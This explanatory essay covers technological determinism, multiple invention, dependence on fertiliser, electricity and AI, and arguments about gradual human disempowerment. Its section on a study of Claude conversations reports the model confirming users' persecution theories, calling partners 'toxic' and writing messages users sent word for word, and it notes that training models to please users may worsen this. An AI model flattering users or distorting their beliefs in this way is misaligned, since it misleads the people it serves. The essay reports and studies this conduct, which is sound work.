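Heilbroner had doubts of his own. He thought machinery largely settles which skills workers need and how managers supervise them, but the Soviet Union had factories without capitalists. He wrote that Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had said the steam-mill gives us the industrial manager rather than the industrial capitalist. Heilbroner already called his position "soft determinism" in 1967. According to Brian Martin's review of the 1994 collection, Heilbroner's new chapter moved further towards a view in which technology and society act on each other. In that chapter he also explained a link that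 the old essay had left vague. Machines change costs and prices, and people who want to make money respond.

Even the original essay limited technological determinism mainly to the West since about 1700. By then, markets were spreading inventions through society, but the public bodies that might have guided them were "still rudimentary". On this account, better government could end technological determinism.

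### How often do people invent the same thing?

In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas went through histories of science and technology and listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The Technium's *Simultaneous Invention* gives some of their examples, including calculus, oxygen, and decimal fractions (worked out by three mathematicians). The list shows that such coincidences happen, but measuring how common they are would also require counting the inventions that had a single inventor.

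For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, took about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 from a Wikipedia list of historically important ones. For each, he looked for other people who had described a workable mechanism, seriously tried to build one, or succeeded or come close. He tried to leave out copies. Thomas Hancock's vulcanised rubber, for example, does not count, because Hancock had examined a sample of Charles Goodyear's. Potter found some independent effort in 105 cases and more than one success or near-success in 72.

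These rates are far higher than those for ordinary research. The economist Matt Clancy collects several estimates in *How common is independent discovery?*, and two of them appear below beside Potter's.

| Discoveries or inventions | Share with more than one discoverer |
|---|---|
| Famous inventions, 1800–1970, counting serious attempts and workable descriptions | 55% |
| The same inventions, counting only successes and near-successes | 38% |
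| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| US patents in formal disputes over who invented first, 1998–2014 | about 0.02% |

The likely reason for the gap is that important problems attract more people. In Clancy's example, if somebody else has a 2.5% chance of making a discovery each year, the chance that nobody has made it after twenty years is 0.975²⁰, or about 60%. At 10% a year, it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. He concludes that the main body of human knowledge would probably have grown much the same without any particular researcher, but many smaller discoveries would be missing.

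Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, go further and call scientific breakthroughs inevitable. They studied 12,564 influential papers that had each largely displaced an older paper, meaning that later researchers cited the new paper without the older one. They counted it as a multiple discovery when several papers displaced the same older one. One of their examples is the double helix of DNA, which they say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed independently of James Watson and Francis Crick in 1953. This is a poor example because Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's X-ray results.

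Independence is hard to establish in other large counts too. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, searched for papers with nearly the same position in the citation network. They checked 80 candidates and confirmed 64 as simultaneous breakthroughs, but only 34 of those were independent. Their definition also includes cases where one team splits a breakthrough between two papers. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) reports more than three independent origins for the most widely repeated features of AI models, but treats its counts as upper bounds because AI researchers read one another's work.

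Wars have sometimes cut this contact between researchers. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when German and Allied scientists largely stopped receiving each other's journals. Their papers' titles grew less alike every year until the war ended. After the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for twenty years, and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. So part of what looks like a fixed order comes from people reading the same journals and working on the same problems.

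Even an independent invention needs people who want it. According to Heilbroner, the French introduced interchangeable parts and the English later did so independently, but the system caught on in neither country because governments and buyers showed little interest. It succeeded in the United States, where labour was expensive and the government supported it. Martin's review describes a similar study by Richard Bulliet, who found that social barriers kept block printing and wheeled transport out of mainstream use in Islamic countries.

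By the replacement test, then, inventors of important things are mostly replaceable. Without Alexander Graham Bell, we would probably have had the telephone from Elisha Gray, whose lawyer went to the patent office on the same day as Bell's. But we can't tell from this who would buy telephones, or whether a state would let its citizens use them freely.

### Did the stirrup produce feudalism?

*Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), by the American historian Lynn White Jr., is the best-known attempt to trace a whole social order to one device, the stirrup. A rider without stirrups who strikes hard with a lance risks pushing himself off his horse. With stirrups and a high saddle, he can hold the lance under his arm and put the weight of the horse behind the blow. White argued that the Frankish ruler Charles Martel grasped this in the early eighth century. Horses and armour were expensive,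 so Martel seized Church land and gave it to followers who would fight for him on horseback. In White's account, the feudal aristocracy grew out of this arrangement.

The historians Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton attacked the book the next year, arguing that White had deduced far too much from scanty evidence. White had also claimed that the English had stirrups before 1066 but did not understand their use, and so lost to Norman cavalry at Hastings. Sawyer thought English and Norman methods of fighting might not have been so different. He wrote that "the stirrup cannot alone explain the changes it made possible", a sentence that the encyclopaedia entry *Technological determinism* draws on.

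Later research has cast doubt on White's dates. Archaeologists have found stirrups in only a few Frankish graves of Martel's time, and clear evidence of massed charges with the lance under the arm comes from around 1100. Comparison with other countries may weaken his argument even more, since Chinese and Byzantine horsemen had stirrups before the Franks did, and neither empire became feudal in the Frankish way.

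White was less of a determinist than this makes him sound. The saying that technology merely opens a door and does not compel anyone to enter comes from his book. The stirrup may well have made armoured horsemen more valuable once kings were already paying soldiers in land. This more modest claim is believable, but the kings and their shortage of money remain part of the explanation.

### What made societies larger?

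Any single case could be an exception, but *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Peter Turchin and colleagues, 2022) uses data on more than 370 societies from 35 regions over some ten thousand years. The data come from Seshat, a databank in which researchers record such things as how many people a state ruled, how many ranks its officials had and which weapons its soldiers carried.

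Turchin and colleagues measured a society's complexity by its size, its levels of hierarchy and the specialisation of its government. They asked which factors in one century predicted greater complexity in the next, allowing for the society's existing complexity and its neighbours' influence. They tested more than 100,000 combinations of 17 possible predictors, representing rival theories about farming, religion, class conflict, public works and war. The best model combined productive agriculture with military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BCE.

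This is probably the best statistical evidence that technology has changed the scale of human societies. In a related 2021 study, Turchin's team examined what drives military technology. World population, links between regions and earlier breakthroughs such as horse riding predicted it well, but the size of the individual state did not. A ruler who disliked cavalry could not stop it from spreading, and if his neighbours had it, he had to find a way to counter it.

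The result also has limits. The Inca ruled perhaps ten million people without iron weapons or horses, so neither was necessary for a large state. The model also explains how large and complex governments became much better than it explains what form they took, since democratic Athens and monarchical Persia both had iron.

Critics of Seshat have mostly objected to its data. In 2020 Edward Slingerland and other scholars complained that research assistants without specialist knowledge had coded much of the data behind an earlier Seshat paper, on belief in gods who punish wrongdoing. The researchers retracted that paper in 2021, after Bret Beheim and colleagues showed that it had treated missing evidence as evidence that people did not believe in such gods. Weapons leave more physical evidence than beliefs do, so the 2022 result should be less prone to this mistake. But large states also leave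 more behind for archaeologists to find, which could make technology and complexity seem more closely linked than they were.

### When people held back

If competition spreads every useful technology, there should be few that people could have developed but chose not to. People have held back from developing some, though in each case unusual circumstances made restraint easier.

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and a 1972 international treaty banned such weapons. The American military gave up little, because germs act slowly, the wind can blow them back over the army that released them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built up a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Still, no country has openly kept such weapons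 since, and none is known to have used them on a large scale.

The ozone agreement of 1987 worked much better. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments knew whom to regulate. DuPont, the largest, earned only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs and expected to sell the replacements. The agreement also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join.

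Human reproductive cloning became a serious possibility in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. Dozens of countries banned it, and there is no credible evidence that anyone has cloned a person. People gave up very little by forgoing it, because most couples who needed help to have a child could use other methods and cloning remained dangerous. In 2018 Chinese scientists reported the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method, two healthy animals from 79 embryos.

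None of these technologies was anywhere near as profitable as AI. Biological weapons had no civilian market, cloning had almost no customers, and the firms that sold CFCs could sell something else. Much of AI's profit is still only expected, but Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $300 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, largely for AI. The record of restraint shows that people can give up a technology when they lose little by doing so or have a substitute, but it contains no example of people giving up one from which so many firms and governments expected so much.

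### The argument over Mechanize

In October 2025 the founders of Mechanize, an American company that aims to automate the whole economy, made a stronger version of Heilbroner's claim that technology advances along a single avenue. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. They call the order of technologies the "tech tree", a term from strategy games. Asterisk's *the universal tech tree* repeats a story that Sid Meier, who designed the computer game *Civilization*, put its tree together after only cursory research and meant to replace it with a real one.

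Much of the evidence cited for the view that technology follows its own course is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of making aluminium in 1886. Barnett and colleagues add that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than ten thousand years apart, both had irrigation, tax officials and professional armies.

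Their argument about bans is more original. They say it is easy to restrict a technology when a substitute works about as well, such as coal or gas in place of nuclear power. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and countries went on building them despite efforts to stop their spread. Cloning would take decades to bring any advantage, so its absence after one generation is weak evidence that bans last. AI that could do any job would bring large advantages quickly, and a country without it would fall far behind. They conclude that full automation is inevitable, and also desirable because it would bring wealth and medical cures.

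This argument explains the cases of restraint too easily. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that it is unfalsifiable, because any technology people develop is taken to have had a decisive advantage and any they don't develop is taken to have lacked one. His objection is partly fair. Barnett and colleagues do name a standard that someone could apply in advance, the size and speed of the advantage, but they don't measure it for any of their examples.

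Drago is more persuasive about the order in which technologies develop. Solar power was once far too expensive to compete with coal. Governments subsidised it for decades because they were worried about the climate, and the price fell until it could compete. Without the subsidies, engineers might still have made solar panels cheap eventually, but later, after the world had built more coal plants. (Renewable sources produced about a third of the world's electricity in 2024. Drago's figure of close to half is their share of generating capacity.)

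Drago also asks why people who believe something is inevitable need to recruit for it, as Mechanize does at the end of its essay. Barnett and colleagues' answer is that people can still choose whether to hasten automation. But if automation is worth hastening, its timing matters, and trying to delay it may be equally reasonable. Believing that something is inevitable may also help to make it so. Technology and Society quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who accept that technology may not drive history but think that influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences".

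Jan Kulveit, a researcher who has written about gradual disempowerment, made a different objection. He grants that humanity does not act as one agent very well at present, but sees no reason to assume that it never will. A civilisation that could make and keep agreements could choose which technologies to develop. Kulveit describes a race between people trying to build the institutions and tools for this and people trying to make human labour worthless. The Mechanize essay does not address this objection, because all its examples come from a world of competing states.

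Other critics argue that delaying a technology can matter even when its arrival is certain. In 1934 Enrico Fermi probably split uranium atoms in Rome without realising it, and chemists in Berlin recognised fission only at the end of 1938. If Fermi had noticed, several governments, including Germany's, could have started work on the bomb well before the war. The war might then have ended very differently, even with the same sequence of discoveries.

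### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic, a leading AI company, has since tried slowing down on its own. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, and alignment means getting a model to act as its developers intend. The company continued smaller-scale research.

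In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Anthropic would have to wait two or three weeks for each day of postponement. The effect is presumably so small because other developers would keep working and Anthropic would continue its own smaller experiments.

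The figure comes from a model and covers only the date when dangerous capabilities arrive. Six weeks of security work could make Anthropic's next system safer even if that date did not change. But Anthropic is one of the three or four strongest developers in the world, and if it can move the date so little, a smaller company can hardly move it at all. Anthropic's leaders can see a problem and change what their own company does, but they can't change what the industry does, like the firm in the race game that holds back while its rival races.

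If all the leading developers waited together, a case the estimate does not cover, the delay might come much closer to the full six weeks, since no rival would fill the gap. Some people in the industry support acting together. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him.

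In November Amodei proposed a law for the leading developers. It would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would use the rules for their own benefit.

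A joint slowdown would share one advantage with the ozone agreement, because few companies can train the strongest models, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the advanced chips they need. But these companies have no harmless substitute to sell, and some of their competitors are in China, where American law does not apply. Each country would also need a way to check that the others were keeping their word. The Soviet Union broke the biological weapons treaty for nearly two decades, and Western governments were not certain until scientists from the programme defected.

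## How far do people depend on machines, and machines on people?

People gave up CFCs and cloning without much trouble because they had little to lose. The loss from giving up any other technology depends on what stops working, how soon, and what people could use instead. When a lift breaks down, an office worker who can take the stairs loses a minute, but a colleague who uses a wheelchair may be unable to work that day.

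### Food without factories

Crops need nitrogen. It makes up more than three quarters of the air, but in a form most plants cannot use. In 1908 the German chemist Fritz Haber found a way to turn it into ammonia, which plants can use, and Carl Bosch scaled the process up for industry. According to Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017), fertiliser made this way feeds between 40% and 50% of humanity, or around four billion people.

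The best-known estimate of the share of people fed by synthetic nitrogen fertilizer, 48%, comes from a 2008 paper by Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues. Our World in Data assumes that the share has not changed since, and notes that a separate estimate for 2019 was similar, at 3.8 billion people. All such estimates are rough, because better seeds, irrigation and tractors also raised yields over the same decades. Rich countries feed much of their grain to animals or turn it into fuel, so their people could lose a large part of the harvest and still eat, though with much less meat.

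Synthetic fertiliser has substitutes, but not enough of them. Peas and beans can take nitrogen from the air, but in western Europe in the late nineteenth century they yielded less than half as much as cereals. Manure also contains nitrogen, but a farm can return to its fields only the nitrogen its animals have eaten, and much of their feed today is grown with synthetic fertiliser.

In 2026 farmers lost part of their fertiliser supply. Conflict in the Gulf escalated in late February, and by mid-March exports through the Strait of Hormuz had fallen by more than 95%, according to Fertilizer Daily's *FAO warns Hormuz closure has become a critical failure point* (2026). The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) estimates in *Protracted Strait of Hormuz crisis could turn into global agrifood catastrophe* that 20% to 45% of exports of key farm supplies depend on the strait. Governments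 coordinate emergency reserves of oil but have none of fertiliser. Farmers could use less fertiliser and harvest less, switch to crops such as soybeans that need less nitrogen, or pay the higher price and risk ruin.

Even so, the harvest was close to a record. In November, FAO's *World Food Situation* (2026) forecast 2,999 million tonnes of cereals for the year, second only to 2025. One reason may be that many farmers had bought their fertiliser before prices rose. The full effect may also come later. FAO had expected lower yields late in 2026 and in 2027, and FAO (2026) reported that fertiliser was least affordable, relative to crop prices, between April and June. World cereal stocks would cover about 32% of a year's use, or nearly four months, which gives people some time to adjust. Some people have much less room to adjust than others. Mingolla and Rosa (2025), in *Low-carbon ammonia production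 is essential for resilient and sustainable agriculture*, count 1.8 billion people who rely on imported fertiliser or imported natural gas, the usual raw material for making it.

A worldwide loss of industry would be far harder to absorb. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) models a catastrophe that cuts off electricity everywhere, such as an extreme solar storm or a series of nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere. It looks at four crops that together supply 57% of the calories people eat. Using data on present-day farming, it estimates how their yields vary with nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, allowing for climate and soil. It then calculates what the yields would be if those inputs were cut.

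In the assumed scenario, farmers still have diesel for their tractors in the first year, but only about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticides, and no electric pumps for irrigation. After that, the fuel, fertiliser and pesticides are gone. Farmers plough with cattle, whose manure is the only nitrogen they can add.

| Crop | Fall in average yield, first year | Fall once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
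| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

North America loses almost 48% on average, and parts of central Europe lose up to 75%. Africa loses less, about 26%, mainly because many of its farmers already use few of these inputs and have low yields.

The figures are probably too optimistic. Moersdorf and colleagues had no good worldwide data on seeds, and most corn farmers buy hybrid seed every year from companies that could no longer supply it. The model also assumes that enough transport survives to deliver food, and that farmers who have only driven tractors can learn to work with oxen. An earlier estimate, based on yields before industrialisation, put the loss at 60%. The statistics also show signs of error, since the model implies that rice would grow better without pesticides.

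People could eat the corn and soybeans that now go to animals, so losing 48% of the wheat would not mean that 48% of people starve. But even a smaller loss could cause famine if frightened governments stopped exporting food. Moersdorf and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's food reserves last four to seven months, so people would have to make most of these changes before the second harvest.

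### Ten hours without electricity

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity. The collapse took about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a report by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, gives several causes. Operators and power stations had not controlled the voltage well enough, the voltage rose quickly, and generators disconnected one after another.

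The economic loss from the blackout was small. CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail* used card payments and cash withdrawals to estimate that Spanish households spent 34% less that day than on a normal Monday. They made up more than half of the shortfall over the next two days. The bank estimates the final loss at less than €400 million, under 0.1% of that quarter's GDP.

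Officials attributed eight deaths to the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, some of them from causes such as generator fumes or candle fires. In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) looked for deaths that officials might have missed by comparing the number of people who died with the number predicted from daily records for 2010 to 2024. In Spain there were 167 more deaths than expected on the day of the blackout and the two days after it, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. Women aged 85 and over accounted for 98 of them. In Portugal there was no clear increase.

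Over the whole week, the increase in Spain was no longer clear either. Some of those who died may have been so frail that they would have died within days anyway, though a longer period also adds random variation. The study cannot show which individuals died because of the blackout, but 167 is a more realistic estimate for Spain than the official count of seven, which includes only the obvious cases.

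A short blackout doesn't show how much people depend on electricity, because they can get by on reserves until it ends. For ten hours, people can eat what is in the cupboard, hospitals can run their generators, and shoppers can wait until the next day. Scaling up the cost of a short blackout therefore greatly underestimates the cost of a long one. If ten hours cost Spain €400 million, simple multiplication would put the cost of a year without electricity at about €350 billion, or roughly a fifth of what the country produces, even though almost nothing in Spain would work.

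### When people lose access to AI

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those elsewhere in Europe, using records from GitHub, a website where people store and share code. In their first analysis, which covered more than 8,000 users, the Italians' output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also searched more for tools to get around such blocks.

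When Kreitmeir and Raschky extended the study to more than 36,000 users, they got a different result. After the ban, less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. Perhaps beginners had been wasting time on ChatGPT's mistakes. The change is also a reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from two days of data.

Outages provide similar experiments. In a 2024 working paper, Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that investors traded fewer shares while ChatGPT was down, especially in companies that had just published news. Someone who loses one AI system can usually switch to another, as users of two Claude models could during the suspension of June 2026. But programmers now give AI much longer tasks than ChatGPT could manage in 2023, so losing every system at once would probably disrupt their work far more than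 losing ChatGPT disrupted the Italians' work.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues deliberately took AI away in a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some pupils practised mathematics with GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. The pupils with ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better in practice than those with books. In the exam, where nobody had AI, they did 17% worse, more because they had failed to learn the skill than because they had lost it. The version that gave hints largely avoided this harm.

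It is harder to test whether experts lose skills they already have. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had started using AI in colonoscopies, where it marks suspicious growths on the doctor's screen. Doctors then used it for some patients and not for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the drop.

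The study was not a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI, and other things changed at the clinics. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. In most trials, AI helps doctors find more. The workload or the mix of patients therefore probably caused at least part of the drop, and any loss of skill was probably smaller than six points.

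Habit, lost skill and indispensability are easy to confuse because people complain in all three cases when a machine stops. The Italian programmers mostly had a habit, since they were working as before within days. If the Polish doctors lost a skill, they could presumably get it back with practice. But farmers could not feed eight billion people on their present diets without synthetic nitrogen, however much they practised, so it is indispensable. None of these studies finds AI indispensable in this sense.

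A machine can become indispensable if nobody is left to teach the skill it replaced. The US Naval Academy dropped its training in navigation by the stars in 2006, when satellite navigation had made it seem pointless. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly because officers feared an enemy could attack the satellites. The academy could do this because enough people still knew how to use a sextant. If clinics ever stop training doctors to find adenomas unaided, they may be unable to revive that training a generation later.

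### What people hand over in conversation

People may also let AI decide things that they could decide themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, using software that analysed them without showing the researchers users' messages. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude and is one of the few organisations that could have done the study.

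By one definition, a conversation is disempowering if it leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their own values. Losing a skill does not necessarily count, because someone who can no longer steer by the stars can still go where they want using satellite navigation.

In some of the worrying cases, Claude confirmed users' elaborate theories that others were persecuting them. In others, it told people that a partner was "toxic" or "narcissistic". Some users repeatedly asked it what to write to someone they were attracted to, and apparently sent its messages word for word. A few later regretted this, and one said "it wasn't me".

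The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025. If each had one conversation a week, a rate of one in a thousand would mean 800,000 such conversations every week.

Sharma and colleagues usually measured the potential for harm, because they could not see what people did after closing the chat. Their evidence of a trend is weaker still. Moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but only among conversations that users had chosen to rate, and the mix of people rating them may have changed over that period. Users gave moderate or severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trains its models to please people in the short run may make the problem worse. The high ratings are also a bad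 sign by the correction test, because people are unlikely to correct something they like.

### Why institutions have needed people

The novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1872 that machines also need people. Engineers took about 12 hours to restore Portugal's electricity and 16 to restore Spain's. Moersdorf and colleagues include a very deadly pandemic among the things that could destroy the world's power grids, because frightened maintenance workers would stay at home.

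Being needed gives people influence that they rarely notice. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without them. People steer these systems openly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. But even if nobody steered them, the systems would have to keep people fed, educated and reasonably cooperative, because they rely on human work and thought. If AI can do that work, people lose the influence that comes from being needed, and their votes, strikes and purchases have less effect, even if no machine rebels.

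Workers have received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Most people have money to spend because someone needs their work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do others. AI could in principle take over nearly all mental work, including whatever new jobs it creates. Employers would have strong reasons to let it, because a firm can copy an AI system in minutes but needs years to train a person, and it pays no social security contributions for software. Young people may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would leave employers even more reliant on AI.

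A strike shows how the two kinds of influence are connected. Suppose a port earns £1 million a day and cannot operate without its dockers. A strike costs the owner £1 million a day, which is a good reason to settle. If machines can do 90% of the work, the same strike costs only £100,000 a day. The dockers' leverage falls to a tenth of what it was, even though their legal right to strike hasn't changed.

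Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, people get richer while their share of the economy shrinks. Suppose people start with 60% of all income, and their income grows by 2% a year while the whole economy grows by 10%. After thirty years they are about 80% richer, but their share has fallen to 0.6 × (1.02/1.10)³⁰, or about 6%. Many people would be happy with that, at least at first. In the absolute version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities, even though the economy looks prosperous.

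States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to almost all men over 21 and many women over 30, after a war in which it had needed them to fight and make munitions. Soldiers can also refuse orders, as they did in August 1991, when Soviet hardliners who had seized power wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament building. The officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. A government with reliable armed robots would not have needed the officers' cooperation.

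A state's need for taxpayers may matter as much as its need for soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded by taxes on AI profits to have little reason to represent its citizens. Oil states are the nearest comparison. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil tended to be less democratic, and one explanation is that their rulers do not need to bargain with taxpayers. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied a much longer period and found that oil did not generally make countries more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one. Its example suggests that strong institutions can survive when rulers no longer need to bargain with taxpayers, although even Norway still relies on its people for most of its work and much of its tax revenue.

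Culture is the least convincing of the three channels. Songs, news and religions have needed people to make them and pass them on, and an idea that badly harmed everyone who held it would tend to run out of believers. AI can now write songs and news, and keep people company. But audiences are harder to replace than songwriters, because advertisers pay to reach people with money and politicians court people with votes. As long as people have money and votes, somebody will want to know what they like. People's influence over culture therefore depends on the economy and the state, and would probably decline only after those had stopped needing people.

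The channels can also weaken one another. A country might use its laws to protect jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on changing the laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think this makes the process hard to stop, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, and people to remain in control of it. They distinguish progress in AI models from the development of useful products, and both from adoption by organisations, which is slow. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings around many small motors rather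 than just replace the steam engine. Hospitals and courts also have good reasons to adopt AI slowly, because mistakes there can do serious harm and somebody is legally responsible for them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that as AI takes over tasks, more and more jobs will consist of telling it what to do and checking the results. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that firms with strict human oversight will lose to firms without it, and that AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to check. Both can be right about different industries. In self-driving cars, the more careful company has done better so far. Cruise lost its permit to run driverless cars in California in 2023 after one of them dragged a pedestrian, and its owner later closed the service, while its more careful competitor Waymo expanded. In share trading, by contrast, computers took over most of the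 decisions years ago because people were too slow.

AI has spread faster than electricity. Only about half of American homes had electricity in 1925, more than forty years after Edison's Pearl Street power station opened, while ChatGPT reached 800 million weekly users in about three years. But Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about uses like letting AI run a hospital, not asking a chatbot for a recipe, so figures for weekly users do not refute it.

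A different objection is that people keep legal power whatever machines can do. No country lets an AI system vote or hold shares. If AI companies make enormous profits, those profits belong to people, who can spend them, and voters can tax them. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work, yet most rich countries spend more on pensions than on schools. Pensioners keep their share because they vote and their families care about them. This is evidence against the idea that institutions look after only the people they need.

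It may not extend to everyone, however. Pensioners live among workers who expect to be pensioners themselves, and there has never been a democracy where hardly any voters were needed for work, taxes or defence. The richest tenth of American households also hold around nine-tenths of the shares, so profits from AI might keep a small group powerful while the majority lost its influence. That would be a serious political change, but the people who owned the machines would still be making history. Kulveit and colleagues need their argument about competition to show that even the owners would lose control. In that argument, an owner who overrules the AI too often will go bankrupt, much as Althusser's generous mill owner did.

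The events of 2026 partly support each side. The fertiliser shock showed how much slack remains in a system that billions of people depend on. Claude's users seem content to hand over some decisions, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect, but severe cases are rare. Anthropic's six-week delay, which forecasters expected to achieve very little, gives some support to their argument about competition. But Amodei's proposal that government should be able to block risky training depends on states still having the power to do so, and nothing in 2026 shows that they have lost it.

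AI development is probably the best place to look for an early handover. The companies that build AI can adopt it without waiting for hospitals or courts to reorganise. The employees who signed the open letter of July 2026 wanted ways to pace this kind of development. Their employers still need them, which gives them some leverage even if nobody in government listens. If AI takes over their research, the companies could ignore a similar letter with little harm to themselves.

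## Are machines becoming agents in their own right?

Ellul, Winner and Haff wrote mostly about technology with no goals. A road makes some journeys easy and others hard, but when the police close it, it stays closed. If one way to reach a goal is blocked, a machine with that goal may look for another, as a company does when one town refuses it a permit. People can give such a machine a goal without telling it how to reach it, so what happens depends partly on what the machine tries.

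### A scale of machine autonomy

Machines differ in how much they settle for themselves. The table runs from the least autonomous to the most.

| What the machine does | What people still decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out a step | The goal, the method and when to act | A thermostat turns on the boiler below 19°C |
| Completes a task | The goal and the method | A trading program sells a million shares in equal portions through the day |
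| Chooses the means | The goal | A trading program varies the size and timing of each sale to get a better price |
| Chooses sub-goals | The final goal | An AI agent with a fault to fix decides to write a test that reproduces it |
| Sets goals for others | At most, the final goal | An AI agent divides up the work and instructs other agents |

Even a thermostat has a goal of a sort, since it measures the temperature and acts to bring it to a set level, but a person chooses that level. An AI agent here is a language model that can use software tools and work through many steps without a person approving each one. Current agents can do everything in the table.

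A machine can be dangerous without having aims of its own. On 1 August 2012 a faulty trading program at the American broker Knight Capital bought and sold shares so fast that the firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The program was following old instructions because technicians had failed to update one of the eight servers it ran on.

### How long can an agent work alone?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how large a task a model can complete without help. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes in about half of its attempts, measured by how long it would take a skilled person. The model itself may work much faster.

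*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published in March, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could finish tasks that take a person about five hours, and that Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, could finish tasks that take about twelve. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and covers public models' ability to do AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, twelve hours in February would become 12 × 2^(7/3.6),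 or about 46 hours, by September, when Astra appeared. Over a full year, the length would grow tenfold.

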